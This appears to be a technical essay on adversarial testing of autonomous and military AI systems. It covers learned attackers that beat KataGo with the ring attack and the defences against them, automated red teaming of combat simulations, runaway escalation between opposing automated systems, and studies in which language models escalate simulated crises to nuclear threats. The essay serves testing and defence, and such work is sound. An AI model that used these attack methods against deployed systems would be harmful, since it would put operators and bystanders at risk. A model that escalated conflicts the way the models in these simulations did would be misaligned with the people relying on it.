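An intelligent opponent also weighs how much each failure is worth to them. If crashing the drone takes 1 unit of effort and is worth 3, while making it hit a bus takes 4 and is worth 20, the opponent will choose the bus. A search for the failure that takes the least effort would return the crash. Common Criteria warns that, except at the extremes, it is hard to turn an attacker's motivation into a probability of attack.

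It is better to rank attacks by how much they cost the attacker than by how often similar disturbances occur naturally, even when the cost estimates are rough. For example, an analyst can misjudge the price of a jammer by a factor of ten and still correctly conclude that the enemy can afford one.

### Fixed sequences and policies that react

An opponent can also watch the system and respond, whereas a tree search in AST returns a sequence of disturbances that stays the same whatever the system does.

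If the system always behaves the same way from a known start, a fixed sequence of disturbances can do as much harm as any opponent that reacts to the system, because the tester can run the opponent once and record its moves. Reacting can do more harm when something varies between runs. Suppose a vehicle picks the left or right gap in a barrier with equal probability. A plan to block the left gap stops it half the time, but an opponent who waits to see which way it turns can stop it every time.

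Qin, Aréchiga and colleagues (2019) proposed trained opponents in *Automatic Testing With Reusable Adversarial Agents* because a fixed sequence of moves can easily stop working when conditions change. In their example, a pursuer on a grid traps a fleeing robot in a corner by moving up three times and left twice. If the two start elsewhere, or the robot moves faster, the same five moves probably fail and the tester has to search again. A policy that chooses each move from the current positions may still work.

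Qin and colleagues trained a pursuer on a four-by-four grid against a robot that moved two squares at a time. The pursuer caught the robot from 68% of starting positions, compared with about 10% for randomly chosen policies. Without retraining, it caught robots that moved one, three or four squares at a time from 68 to 73% of positions. On a ten-by-ten grid, its success rate fell to 9%, compared with only 0.3% for a random policy. They also proved that an attack still works after the system changes if the change is small compared with the margin by which the attack originally succeeded.

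In every test, the robot followed the same rule of moving away from the pursuer. The results therefore show that the pursuer can be reused when the speed, position or map changes, but they give little evidence of how it would perform against a robot with a new strategy.

The pursuer had to obey limits, since one that could jump straight onto the robot would win without revealing anything about the robot. In the driving tests, the limits included traffic rules. The limits on an enemy should instead describe what it is able to do, because it has no reason to follow such rules.

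### Best response, patches and equilibrium

A patrol of robot vehicles can take the coast road or the valley, and an enemy can set an ambush on one of the two routes. The valley is narrow, so an ambush there destroys more vehicles. The table gives the number of vehicles lost.

| | Ambush on the coast road | Ambush in the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Patrol takes the coast road | 1 | 0 |
| Patrol takes the valley | 0 | 3 |

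A *best response* is the policy that does best against a fixed opposing policy. If the patrol's software always takes the coast road, the enemy's best response is to wait there, and the patrol loses one vehicle per trip. When the software is fixed, only the enemy makes decisions, so ordinary reinforcement learning can look for the best response, as *Approximate exploitability* (2020) explains. A search for failures also looks for a best response if its reward counts only harm to the system.

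Suppose engineers now study the record. Every ambush has been on the coast road, so a disturbance model fitted to the record would give an ambush in the valley a probability of zero. The engineers patch the software to use the valley, and it passes every test that replays the old attack. But the enemy moves to the valley, and the patrol loses three vehicles per trip. If the engineers patched the software to return to the coast road, the enemy would move back there too.

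*Transfer Learning for Efficient Iterative Safety Validation* (2020), which deals with testing successive versions of a system, assumes that the disturbances and the reward stay the same while the system's behaviour changes. This assumption is reasonable for weather, but an intelligent opponent will change its attack in response to the new version.

The patrol can escape the cycle by choosing its route at random. If it takes the coast road with probability $q$, an ambush there destroys $q$ vehicles per trip on average, and an ambush in the valley destroys $3(1-q)$. These are equal when $q$ is 3/4, so the patrol then loses an average of 0.75 vehicles per trip wherever the enemy waits. If the enemy also chooses the coast road with probability 3/4, the two policies form a *Nash equilibrium*, meaning that neither side can do better by changing only its own policy.

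*Exploitability* measures how far a policy is from equilibrium. For the patrol, it is the loss against the enemy's best response minus the loss at equilibrium, following the definition in *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023).

| Trips on the coast road | Enemy's best response | Vehicles lost per trip | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | Coast road | 1 | 0.25 |
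| 75% | Either | 0.75 | 0 |
| 50% | Valley | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| None | Valley | 3 | 2.25 |

For real software, testers can only approximate the best response by training an attacker. A poorly trained attacker makes the software look less exploitable than it is. Each attacker is also specific to the version of the software it was trained against. *Beyond Reasoning* (2025) measured how exploitable a program for the bluffing game Liar's Poker was by training attackers against frozen copies of it, with a separate attacker for each playing position.

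A route policy with zero exploitability can still lose vehicles, because it stops the enemy from gaining by prediction but does not make an ambush less destructive. If engineers armour the vehicles so that a valley ambush also destroys only one, the equilibrium becomes an even split between the routes, and the average loss falls to 0.5 vehicles per trip.

The guarantee of 0.75 depends on the numbers in the table and on the enemy being unable to predict the random choice. It also assumes the two sides' interests are exactly opposed. If the enemy cares more about filming a burning vehicle than about how many it destroys, modeling the game requires a second table for the enemy's payoffs.

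### Deception, feints and changing the rules

The table describes a single trip, so it leaves out anything the enemy does on one trip to influence the next. If the patrol's software learns from recent attacks, the enemy could stage a few small ambushes on the coast road until the software switches to the valley, then attack there in force. A test that scored each trip separately would record the early ambushes as weak attacks.

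Game theory can describe bluffing, as in poker, but someone has to list the possible signals and what each side might conclude from them. Kott and Ownby (2015), in *Toward a Research Agenda in Adversarial Reasoning*, treat detecting deception as a separate problem that also requires models of how people perceive a situation and make decisions. They describe a program called CADET that planned US Army ground operations, including likely enemy reactions. Nine officers graded its plans alongside human ones without knowing which were which. The program's plans averaged 4.2 out of 10 and the human plans 4.4. The officers never felt that the program paid too little attention to the enemy, even though it could not reason about deception or concealment. Expert reviewers could similarly fail to notice that a set of tests leaves these out.

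An enemy can also change the encounter itself. If it destroys a bridge on the coast road, the patrol has to use the valley and loses three vehicles per trip. It could also attack the depot where the vehicles recharge, or put civilian cars in the patrol's path so that the software stops the vehicles. None of these moves is in the table, so the equilibrium gives no protection against them.

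## Learned opponents as automated red teams in combat simulation

A simulated battle has too many possible moves for an analyst to list every outcome in a table, as in the patrol example, where the enemy had only two places to wait. Military analysts traditionally rely on a red team of experts who play the enemy, but experts can try only a few plans. In *automated red teaming*, a program plays the enemy ("Red") thousands of times against a fixed defence ("Blue") and keeps the plans that work best.

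### Evolving the enemy's behaviour

The first versions used *agent-based simulations*, in which each guard, soldier or boat follows a few simple rules. Numbers in the rules set traits such as how aggressive an agent is or how closely it stays with its group. An evolutionary search can vary Red's numbers just as the Navy's genetic algorithms varied faults.

*Breaking Blue*, by Upton, Johnson and McDonald, described an early test from the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit that does research for the US government. Red attacked a fixed structure, and Blue's settings never changed. The search kept 80 versions of Red, ran each 50 times to average out luck, and repeated this for 25 generations, for a total of 100,000 simulated attacks. The researchers found that changing settings alone gave the search too little freedom to produce new kinds of attack, so they proposed letting it change the structure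 of the agents too.

Singapore's DSO National Laboratories built a larger framework on the same idea. In one simulated urban battle, its search improved Red's survivability by 27% while changing only Red's behaviour settings. Blue's plan must therefore have depended partly on how Red behaved. However, this does not show that Red was more successful, because a force can survive longer by fighting less.

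Decraene, Chandramohan and colleagues (2010), in *Evolvable Simulations Applied to Automated Red Teaming*, let the search change Red's routes as well. Seven Blue vessels patrolled an anchorage holding ten merchant ships, and five Red boats attacked from the north and south. The search chose each boat's start and end points and between one and five turning points along the way. It also set how aggressive the boats were, how closely they kept together and how firmly they held to their routes. The search had two objectives, destroying merchant ships and keeping Red's boats alive, so it returned a range of trade-offs between them. Each search tested 20,000 plans and simulated each plan 30 times.

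Of the 139 best attack plans, 137 had only one turning point, although Decraene and colleagues had expected elaborate attacks in which some boats drew the patrols away while others struck. They suggested that the anchorage was so small that five boats could cover it with simple routes. An earlier study of the same scenario had found three turning points to be best. That result probably came from the simulator too, because its time limit ended each battle before a boat could reach a fourth.

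They then enlarged the anchorage, doubled the number of merchant ships to 20 and left Red with a single boat. This time 43 of the 46 best plans had at least two turning points. The table compares two of them.

| Red's route | Merchant ships destroyed, on average | Chance that Red's boat survives |
|---|---|---|
| Two turning points | 9.6 | 20% |
| Five turning points | 9.3 | 80% |

The longer route went through gaps in the patrol pattern and avoided the Blue vessels altogether. A search that counted only merchant ships would have ranked the shorter route higher, and the planner might never have learned about the gaps.

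When only Red evolves, people still have to repair Blue's plan by hand. Other researchers had been trying to automate these repairs since 2002 by evolving both sides, so that Blue searches for ways to counter the attacks Red finds. In one Singaporean trial, five rounds of this took about 28,000 simulations and 20 hours on a computing cluster. According to Decraene and colleagues, evolving both sides produces plans that hold up against a wider range of attacks, but their performance against several different Red tactics is only average.

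### Training an opponent against a frozen system

Reinforcement learning can give Red a full policy, so that each move depends on what the system under test has just done. If the system stays fixed, the training approximates a best response to it. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, call their version "victim-play". The same steps would work for a combat program:

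1. The tester freezes the system, so that it no longer learns, and puts a copy in the simulator.
2. A separate neural network controls the opponent. It starts with random settings, which encourages it to explore instead of repeating the system's own style of play.
3. The two sides play many complete encounters. At the end of each, the opponent receives a reward, such as 1 for a win and 0 for a loss.
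4. The training program adjusts the opponent's network to favour moves that led to wins. It uses only the opponent's moves as examples, because learning from the system's moves would teach the opponent to imitate it.
5. A random opponent almost never beats a strong system, so the tester starts with a weaker version of the system and moves to a stronger one whenever the opponent wins often enough.
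6. The tester plays the finished opponent against the full-strength system and counts the wins.

Wang's team also let the opponent look several moves ahead, using the frozen system's own network to predict the replies. This requires what they call gray-box access, where the attacker can feed any position to the network and read its output but can't see its weights.

In *self-play*, one program plays both sides and learns from both. This is the usual way to build a strong game player, but it tests the player poorly because the program faces only opponents with its own habits. In rock-paper-scissors, a program that always plays rock learns to play paper, then scissors, then rock again, and may keep repeating this cycle. An opponent trained against a frozen version that always plays rock quickly learns to play paper and wins every time.

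StarCraft II, a video game of economic and military strategy, also has no single best strategy, as DeepMind (2019) pointed out when it introduced its StarCraft program, AlphaStar. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in a *league*, a large pool of current and past players that included *exploiters*, which were trained only to beat the main players. An exploiter could be useless against everyone else, but once it found a weakness, the main players had to learn to defend against it while still beating the rest of the pool. League training improves the main players during the search for weaknesses, whereas attacking a frozen system tests the exact version that someone plans to use.

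Engineers also use learned opponents to make controllers more robust. In *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Robust Control of Fixed-Wing Aircraft under Model Uncertainty* (2025), a flight controller and a destabilising adversary take turns learning, with one frozen while the other trains. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) compares several training schemes on a wind farm. Self-play produced the strongest adversary against an expert controller, so training against an opponent that is also learning can yield a good attacker. Four of the adversaries cut the expert's power output almost to that of a farm that doesn't steer its turbines.

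### The attacks on KataGo

The best evidence that a trained opponent can find failures that ordinary play misses comes from the board game Go. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, learned through self-play and plays far better than any human.

Training Wang and colleagues' first attacker took 0.13% as much computing as training KataGo. The attacker won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without looking ahead, which is still the level of a very strong human. It exploited the scoring rules used for computer Go, which give a player no credit for territory that still contains enemy stones, even hopeless ones. The attacker left a few stones in KataGo's territory, KataGo passed too early, and the game ended with the attacker ahead on points. A simple hand-written attack also won almost half its games as white.

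The team added a rule that kept KataGo from passing too early, and the attacker then lost all 1,000 of its games. They then trained a new attacker against the repaired program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

The new attacker builds a small group of stones, lets KataGo surround it, then surrounds KataGo's ring from outside and captures the whole ring. KataGo misses many chances to save its stones. For most of the game it estimates its chance of winning at over 99%, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

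KataGo plays better when it examines more positions before each move, but this did not stop the attack:

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None (no look-ahead) | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Searching ten million positions for a single move takes more than an hour on a powerful home computer. Training the attacker took the equivalent of about six years on one graphics processor, or 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

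Human amateurs easily beat the attacker at Go, which is strong evidence that it won by exploiting a specific weakness and not by being a better player. In *Approximate exploitability*, a separate team had used a similar method against a replica of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game program, and won 65% of games when the replica examined 800 positions per move.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on Wang's team, studied the attacker's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer. Pelrine won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, including one in which the bot started with nine extra stones. A human professional with that advantage would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the method against several more leading Go programs.

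KataGo had been public since 2019, and many professionals used it for practice and analysis, but as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either weakness before. A combat program would probably get much less outside scrutiny before its first battle than KataGo did.

### Three defences and new attacks on each

KataGo's developer responded to the ring attack in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of KataGo's training games from positions where the attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning against versions that looked ahead. Wang's team then gave the attacker about 50% more training, after which it won 47% of 400 games against a defended version that examined 4,096 positions per move.

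Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. In one, they ran nine rounds of training in which an attacker learned to beat KataGo and KataGo then learned to beat the attacker. In the other, they trained a new Go program that used a *vision transformer*, in case the weakness came from KataGo's type of neural network. They then trained new attackers against every defended program.

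| Defended program | Positions examined per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo of December 2023, trained on ring positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same program | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo of May 2024, trained on more such positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27% figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the same research. All five results in the table came from variations on the ring attack. The shapes differ in ways that hardly matter to a human defender, but a program trained against one shape often failed against the next. Another attacker found a new method without rings, which got the December 2023 version of KataGo to give away two stones for no reason. It won 91% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move.

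The defences did make attacks harder. In the nine-round experiment, the attacker used 18 times as much computing as the defender. But counting KataGo's original training, the final attacker had used only about a quarter as much as the program it beat. An enemy who needs only one working attack could easily accept using that much computing.

The experiment also shows that testing with a single attacker can be misleading. One attacker trained against the nine-round program won 81% of games when the program examined 512 positions per move, but 4% at 4,096, and further training did not help. A tester with only that attacker might have recommended 4,096 positions as a safe setting, but the attacker from the final round won 42% of games against the same program when it examined 65,536 positions per move.

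Go is in some ways an easy case for defence, because the rules never change, the attacker can only place a stone or pass, and the program starts out far better than any human. However, the weakness may be specific to how Go programs learn. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, since every system known to have the weakness trained on games that it or a closely related program played against itself. They suggest league-like training as a possible remedy but did not test it.

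### AlphaDogfight and head-on attacks

In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held the final of its AlphaDogfight Trials, a contest in which programs from eight teams flew simulated F-16s in close combat with guns only. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot five times out of five.

Heron's program often flew straight at the other aircraft and fired just before they passed. Air Force training rules forbid head-on gun attacks because of the risk of collision, so pilots have little chance to practise against them.

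The simulation made the tactic easier than it would be in the air. The program had the exact position and speed of the other aircraft, whereas a real fighter relies on imperfect sensors. The simulator also registered damage whenever an aircraft was inside a narrow cone between 500 and 3,000 feet in front of its opponent's nose, without tracking individual bullets. Two aircraft approaching head-on at 400 knots each close from 3,000 to 500 feet in less than two seconds. A real attacker would have to find the target, aim and hit it in that time, then avoid a collision.

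Head-on attacks might still be a threat in real combat. The simulator gave the opponent perfect information that it would not have in a real fight, but an enemy whose aircraft has no pilot might accept the risk of collision. A tester could add realistic sensor errors and bullets, retrain the opponent and see whether it still attacks head-on. If it does, the training rule has left pilots unprepared for an attack that an enemy could really make.

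Heron's program was built to win dogfights in general, so the trials were not an attack on a frozen system. Published attacks as thorough as the one on KataGo are hard to find for air-combat programs, although the tools for one are now readily available. *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* (Search, 2025) describes free software that puts a realistic F-16 model into a standard reinforcement-learning package. Users can set up their own adversaries, sensors and boundaries in days, whereas learning to modify other air-combat simulators may take months.

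### Gamebreaker and the rules of the game

An enemy can also gain an advantage with a new weapon, which in effect changes the rules of the game. DARPA studied this in Gamebreaker, a program that began in May 2020 and has since ended. It borrowed the idea of *balance* from video games. DARPA defined a balanced game as one in which two equally skilled players each win about half the time. Game companies want balance because it makes games more fun, but a military wants to know which new capability, tactic or rule change would upset that balance most.

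DARPA's *Gamebreaker AI Effort Gets Under Way* (2020) lists nine teams, including Heron Systems. Each team had to develop its method on one game and then try it on a second, to show that the method did not depend on features specific to the first. The call for proposals, DARPA's *Gamebreaker*, limited each award to $1 million over 18 months. It also required the teams to predict the effects of changes the government would choose, partly to avoid "trivial or absurd solutions".

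In *Game Balancing using Koopman-based Learning*, Avila, Fonoberova and colleagues (2021) studied a small StarCraft II battle between two kinds of unit, Marines and Roaches. They varied each side's health and attack strength by up to 50% in 601 combinations, played each combination ten times, and fitted a fast approximate model to the 6,010 battles. The outcome depended mostly on the Marines' attack strength and very little on the other three values. Experienced players already knew this, and upgrading the Marines' attack early is a common strategy.

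A weapon's designer could use the same idea to find which enemy improvement to worry about most, such as a longer sensor range or a faster missile. But Avila and colleagues used the same trained players for every combination and assumed they remained equally skilled. A real enemy with a stronger weapon would learn new tactics. If the simulated players keep using the old ones, the results may understate how much the weapon matters.

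Northrop Grumman's team worked with *Command: Modern Operations*, a detailed commercial simulation of air and naval warfare that models real ships, aircraft and sensors. The company told Breaking Defense that it was looking for "broken states", in which one side gains an unexpected advantage. Breaking Defense's *DARPA Wants Wargame AI To Never Fight Fair* notes that users can replace the game's public data with more accurate figures, such as secret missile speeds. Accurate figures matter because a planner cannot use an advantage that depends on a wrong missile speed. The first tests were to use only other programs as opponents.

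### Language models as the enemy

DARPA has also tried to automate the enemy in the Army's large war games. According to DOT&E's *COMBAT* (2023), the people who play Red in these games rely on long-established tactics. The COMBAT project aimed to replace them with a simulated brigade that adapts to what Blue does. In May 2026, DARPA invited proposals for a later program, *DISCORD*, which is meant to produce a wide range of good strategies instead of a single best one. DARPA intends these strategies for commanders, but a tester could use them to avoid finding the same weakness repeatedly.

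Large language models can also play Red. They need no training against a particular system, and their training text includes a great deal about military history, deception and politics. The evidence on how well they play is changing quickly. *WGSR-Bench* (2025) concluded that language models were still at an early stage in strategic reasoning, but it based this on a single example model in a partly finished wargame program. *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (April 2026) cites research in which leading models devised strategies in simulated military crises and weighed the risk of escalation.

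Other studies test the models themselves. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) puts ordinary commercial models in command in simulated conflicts and examines the legal risk and moral harm of their decisions. It builds on a 2024 study by Rivera and colleagues that scored how far models escalated when they played nations. These results help show whether a model is fit to advise a commander, but they don't measure how well it finds an opponent's weaknesses.

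A language model and a trained attacker would probably find different attacks. A language model could suggest attacking the depot where the patrol vehicles recharge. Reinforcement learning can find that attack only if the simulator already has a depot and lets Red attack it. But a language model would be unlikely to guess the exact shape of a trap like the one in Go, which took an enormous number of games against KataGo to discover. A tester could combine the two by asking a language model for plans, adding the promising ones to the simulator and training an attacker on each.

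### What the opponent learns to want

The ring attack works from many positions because the attacker chooses each move in response to the board. A fixed sequence of moves could not do that, which is the main reason to train an opponent. If the system's weakness shows up within a few seconds of a bad start, a search over starting conditions may find it much sooner than training an opponent would. MADRID, a method described in *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), searches for varied situations in which a game-playing program plays badly, without training an attacker.

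Learned opponents also transfer poorly to other systems. Without retraining, the attacker that beat KataGo in 97% of games won only 6.1% against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other strong Go programs. This doesn't matter in a test of KataGo itself, but the tester has to plan for retraining after each software update. That retraining could be slow, because a detailed combat simulator may run far more slowly than a game of Go.

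In Go the reward is simple, because one player wins and the other loses. In a combat simulation the tester has to choose what to reward Red for. Suppose Red earns 1 point for each interceptor that a warship wastes and 10 points for each hit on the ship. An attacker that sends only decoys and makes the ship waste 30 interceptors scores 30. One that makes the ship waste five interceptors and hits it twice scores 25. Training will favour the decoys, and the tester may never see the attack that gets through. If a hit is worth 20 points instead, the second attacker scores 45 and ranks first. The tester should therefore train separate opponents for separate aims, as with the different failure events for the loitering munition.

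An opponent rewarded for winning, and penalized when its own side suffers, will also learn to avoid outcomes that are bad for both sides, such as mutual escalation, even if two real weapons could easily trigger one by reacting to each other.

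## Searching for runaway interactions between two opposing autonomous systems

Two autonomous weapons could start an unintended exchange that ruins both sides. They may keep reacting to each other until they oscillate or escalate. An engineer who examined either program alone would find nothing to fix, because each can meet all of its own requirements.

### Gains above and below 1

Suppose Blue and Red each answer the other's last move with one of a fixed relative size, called the *gain*. A system with a gain of 0.8 answers a move of size 10 with one of size 8. If Blue's gain is $b$ and Red's is $r$, each round trip (one reply from each side) multiplies the incident by $br$. After $n$ round trips, an incident that began at size $m_0$ has size

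$$m_n = m_0\,(br)^n .$$

It dies out if $br$ is below 1 and grows if $br$ is above 1. The table keeps Blue's gain at 0.8.

| Red's gain | Change per round trip | Size of an incident of 10 after ten round trips |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −36% | 0.1 |
| 1.0 | −20% | 1.1 |
| 1.25 | None | 10 |
| 1.4 | +12% | 31 |
| 2.0 | +60% | 1,100 |

Blue's testers may have only a copy of Blue to test against, in which case they would see only the first row, where every incident fades. Blue might be required never to reply with more force than it received, and it meets that requirement in every row. Red might be required to reply with enough extra force to discourage a repeat, and a gain of 1.4 could satisfy that. Red's testers would be more likely to notice the danger, because two copies of Red nearly double the force of an incident on each round trip.

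### Delays and firing thresholds

In this model, slower replies don't change the growth per round trip, but they give people more time to step in. At 12% growth per round trip, an incident becomes ten times as large after about 20 round trips. That takes about 40 seconds if each side replies in one second, and about 40 minutes if each takes a minute.

Delay does more harm when both systems keep correcting the same quantity. Imagine two rival patrol boats that shadow each other, each with orders to hold a distance of 500 metres. At every step, each boat moves so as to remove 40% of the error it measured. If the measurements are two steps old, the error $e$ follows

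$$e_{t+1} = e_t - 0.8\,e_{t-2}.$$

| Step | 0 | 4 | 8 | 13 | 18 | 22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error in metres, one boat correcting and the other on a fixed course | 100 | −44 | −6 | 11 | −9 | 6 |
| Error in metres, both boats correcting | 100 | −156 | 215 | −320 | 455 | Collision |

If their measurements were up to date, the same two boats would cut an error of 100 metres to 20 metres in one step and 4 metres in two. Because their measurements are old, each boat overcorrects for an error that the other has already removed. Either boat would pass a test against a scripted boat on a fixed course, but in this case a test against a copy of itself would expose the problem, provided that the simulator included the delay.

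Thresholds make the result depend on how the incident begins. Suppose Blue has a gain of 0.8 and Red 1.4, and both ignore any move smaller than 10. If Blue opens with a move of 11, Red responds with 15.4, Blue with 12.3, and the exchange grows. If Red opens with 11, Blue responds with 8.8, which Red ignores, and the incident ends. A tester who tried only small incidents, or only ones that Red began, could conclude that the pair was stable.

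A firing threshold can also sustain an exchange when both gains are below 1, because a side that fires can't fire less than one missile. Suppose both sides have a gain of 0.8 but answer any move of size 10 or more with at least one missile, which counts as 20. An incident of size 9 fades, but one of size 11 leads each side to answer the other with a missile until one side runs out.

### Two pricing programs and a book about flies

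In 2011 two booksellers' pricing rules drove an out-of-print biology book, *The Making of a Fly*, above 23 million dollars on Amazon. The biologist Michael Eisen tracked the prices daily in his post *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011), which the AI Incident Database reproduces. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, which made profnath's copy the cheapest. A few hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own the book and needed the higher price to cover buying a copy if anyone ordered one.

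Each rule made some commercial sense, but neither had an upper limit. Together they multiplied the price by $0.9983 \times 1.270589$, or about 1.268, every day. At that rate, the higher price took eight days to rise from $3,536,675.57, which Eisen saw early on, to its peak of $23,698,655.93. From a starting price of $135, the climb would have taken about 51 days. On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because a person had noticed, and bordeebook's soon fell to $134.97.

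Testing profnath's rule against a copy of itself would have shown the price falling by about 0.3% per round, while testing bordeebook's rule the same way would have shown it rising by 61% per round.

Eisen and the people he talked to soon began to think of ways to exploit the two sellers, since anyone could predict their next prices to five digits. Predictable weapons can be exploited too. A third country that wanted two others to fight would only need to stage an opening incident large enough to cross their weapons' thresholds.

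### The flash crash of May 2010

The crash in US financial markets on 6 May 2010 involved many programs and a large push from outside. Staff of two regulators, the CFTC and the SEC, reconstructed it in the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*. Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, in *The Flash Crash*, quote that reconstruction at length and add an analysis of the trading records. The main events were these:

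1. At 2:32 p.m. a fund's program began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which track the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. It aimed to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and resell very quickly, were among the first buyers. Other traders bought contracts and sold the underlying shares, which spread the pressure to the stock market.
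3. Between 2:41 and 2:44 the price of the contracts fell by about 3%.
4. By 2:45:28 buyers' outstanding orders covered fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1% of the level at the start of the day. The exchange's software halted trading for five seconds, and the price then steadied and began to recover.

The selling rule set sales at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, on the assumption that a busier market could absorb more, but volume also included contracts that traders merely passed among themselves. If each contract sold led to more than about 11 contracts of trading in the next minute, the rule would have sped up the sale even with no new investors. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* quotes official figures showing that, in the worst 14 seconds, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, about 49% of the total, and kept only about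 200 of them. The sale took 20 minutes, whereas the same fund had once taken more than five hours to sell 75,000 contracts using a mixture of manual trading and programs that also factored in price and time.

Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders' holdings moved with prices in the same way during the crash as on the three days before it. A tester who watched those programs on an ordinary day would have seen the same behaviour as during the crash. The crash is less clear evidence of a runaway interaction than the book prices, though, because a sale of 75,000 contracts might have overwhelmed the traders who normally pass contracts from sellers to buyers even without feedback. Those traders never held more than 6,000 contracts between them.

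During the crash, a five-second pause was enough to stop the fall in the E-mini. Stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once a price drops below a set level, pushed some individual shares down further after the index had begun to recover. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60% away from those of a few minutes earlier. CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a rule that makes exchanges stop trading in a stock for five minutes if its price moves 10% in five minutes. Two opposing weapons have no equivalent authority that could halt both, and a commander who pauses one side gives up its defence for that time.

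### What to vary and what to score

A search for runaway interactions needs two policies that respond to each other, but in the method of Lee and colleagues, the search controls the other vehicles. The collision-avoidance tests came close because both aircraft carried the same software, and the triple altitude crossing under TCAS resulted from repeated reactions on both sides.

With both policies live, the search can set three things. It can change the opening incident, including its size, who caused it and whether it was an accident. It can change the delays on each side, which come from sensors, radio links and human approval. It can also change Red's policy. There are several ways to score the result:

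| Score | How to compute it | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Growth rate | $\frac{1}{n}\ln\frac{m_n}{m_0}$ over $n$ round trips | A steady exchange of missiles, where growth is zero |
| Rungs climbed | Highest step reached on a ladder of increasingly serious actions, minus the opening step | Endless oscillation at a low level |
| Failure to settle | Time until both sides have been quiet for a set period | A short burst that does great damage and then stops |

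The growth rate is useful early in a search because it varies with the systems' gains even when every incident dies out. With Blue's gain at 0.8, raising Red's gain from 0.8 to 1.0 and then 1.2 raises the growth rate from −0.45 to −0.22 and then −0.04, so the search can rank higher gains as more dangerous before it has produced any escalation.

Any of these scores can also reward an ordinary fault in one system, such as a Blue weapon that fires at everything. The tester can rule out such faults by repeating each bad run twice, once with Red scripted and once with Blue scripted. The failure comes from the interaction only if both scripted runs pass.

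### Standing in for an opponent's software

Blue's testers will rarely be able to obtain Red's software, but they can write several families of plausible policies, each with a few adjustable settings, and run the search over them. One family might respond to the last move with a fixed multiple of it, and another might ignore everything below a threshold and fire a fixed salvo once it is crossed. A third could consist of opponents trained with different aims, and a fourth of language models given different instructions.

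A policy with a long memory shows why testing one family of policies is not enough. Suppose Red responds with 30% of all the harm Blue has done so far, while Blue still responds to Red's last move with a gain of 0.8. After Blue's opening move of 10, Red replies with 3 and Blue with 2.4, so the incident appears to be fading. But Blue's total harm grows by 24% per round trip, and Red's replies grow with it. By its eighth reply, Blue is using more force than in its opening move. A tester who stopped after one or two round trips, or who tried only policies that respond to the last move, would have missed this escalation.

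### Interacting automated vehicles

The most developed searches over live systems come from road traffic. In July 2026, Cavaleri and colleagues published EVITA, a tool that puts two to eight self-driving cars on a simulated road and lets them all react. They show why it is needed with an example of two cars on crossing paths. Each car avoids a collision when the other follows a script, but they collide when both are live.

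EVITA uses a genetic algorithm to vary the number of cars, their starting positions, speeds and destinations, and the timing of traffic lights. It favours scenarios with many interactions, interactions unlike those it has already found, and few cars. Having few cars helps engineers because a crash between two cars is easier to understand than one among eight.

In tests of Baidu's Apollo software on a street map, EVITA found 53 collisions of 14 distinct types, classified by point of impact, relative speed and angle. DoppelTest, an earlier tool that scores collisions and traffic violations directly, found 30 collisions of four types. Cavaleri and colleagues conclude that more varied interactions lead to more varied collisions. Their highway and suburban tests support this, but the Apollo test does not, because DoppelTest produced slightly more varied interactions there and still found fewer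 types of collision.

In each test, all the cars ran copies of the same driving software, an arrangement that hides the danger in the gain model. The cars also had the common goal of avoiding a crash. The search method would work with software from two manufacturers or two armed forces, but the collision counts are weak evidence of what it would find in those cases.

### Language models in simulated crises

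Researchers have begun to simulate two-sided crises with language models as national leaders. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Schneider and colleagues, 2024) found some escalation in all five models tested. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play 21 nuclear crises against each other and against copies of themselves. Each turn, both sides simultaneously chose from a ladder of 30 actions, from surrender to full nuclear war at level 1,000. The table shows three games from the same crisis over an alliance.

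| Players | Highest level reached | Length |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 against itself | 125, nuclear signalling | 40 turns |
| GPT-5.2 against Claude | 575, past the tactical nuclear threshold of 450 | 19 turns |
| Claude against Gemini | 850, threat of a strategic nuclear strike | 16 turns |

A tester who had paired GPT-5.2 only with its copy would have seen 40 fairly calm turns. But in another crisis, two copies of Claude reached the nuclear level on the fourth turn and ended the game on the seventh. Each of these results comes from a single game, and the companies have since released newer models. The levels are also labels without a common unit, so a search could count how many levels the game climbed but could not calculate a meaningful growth rate.

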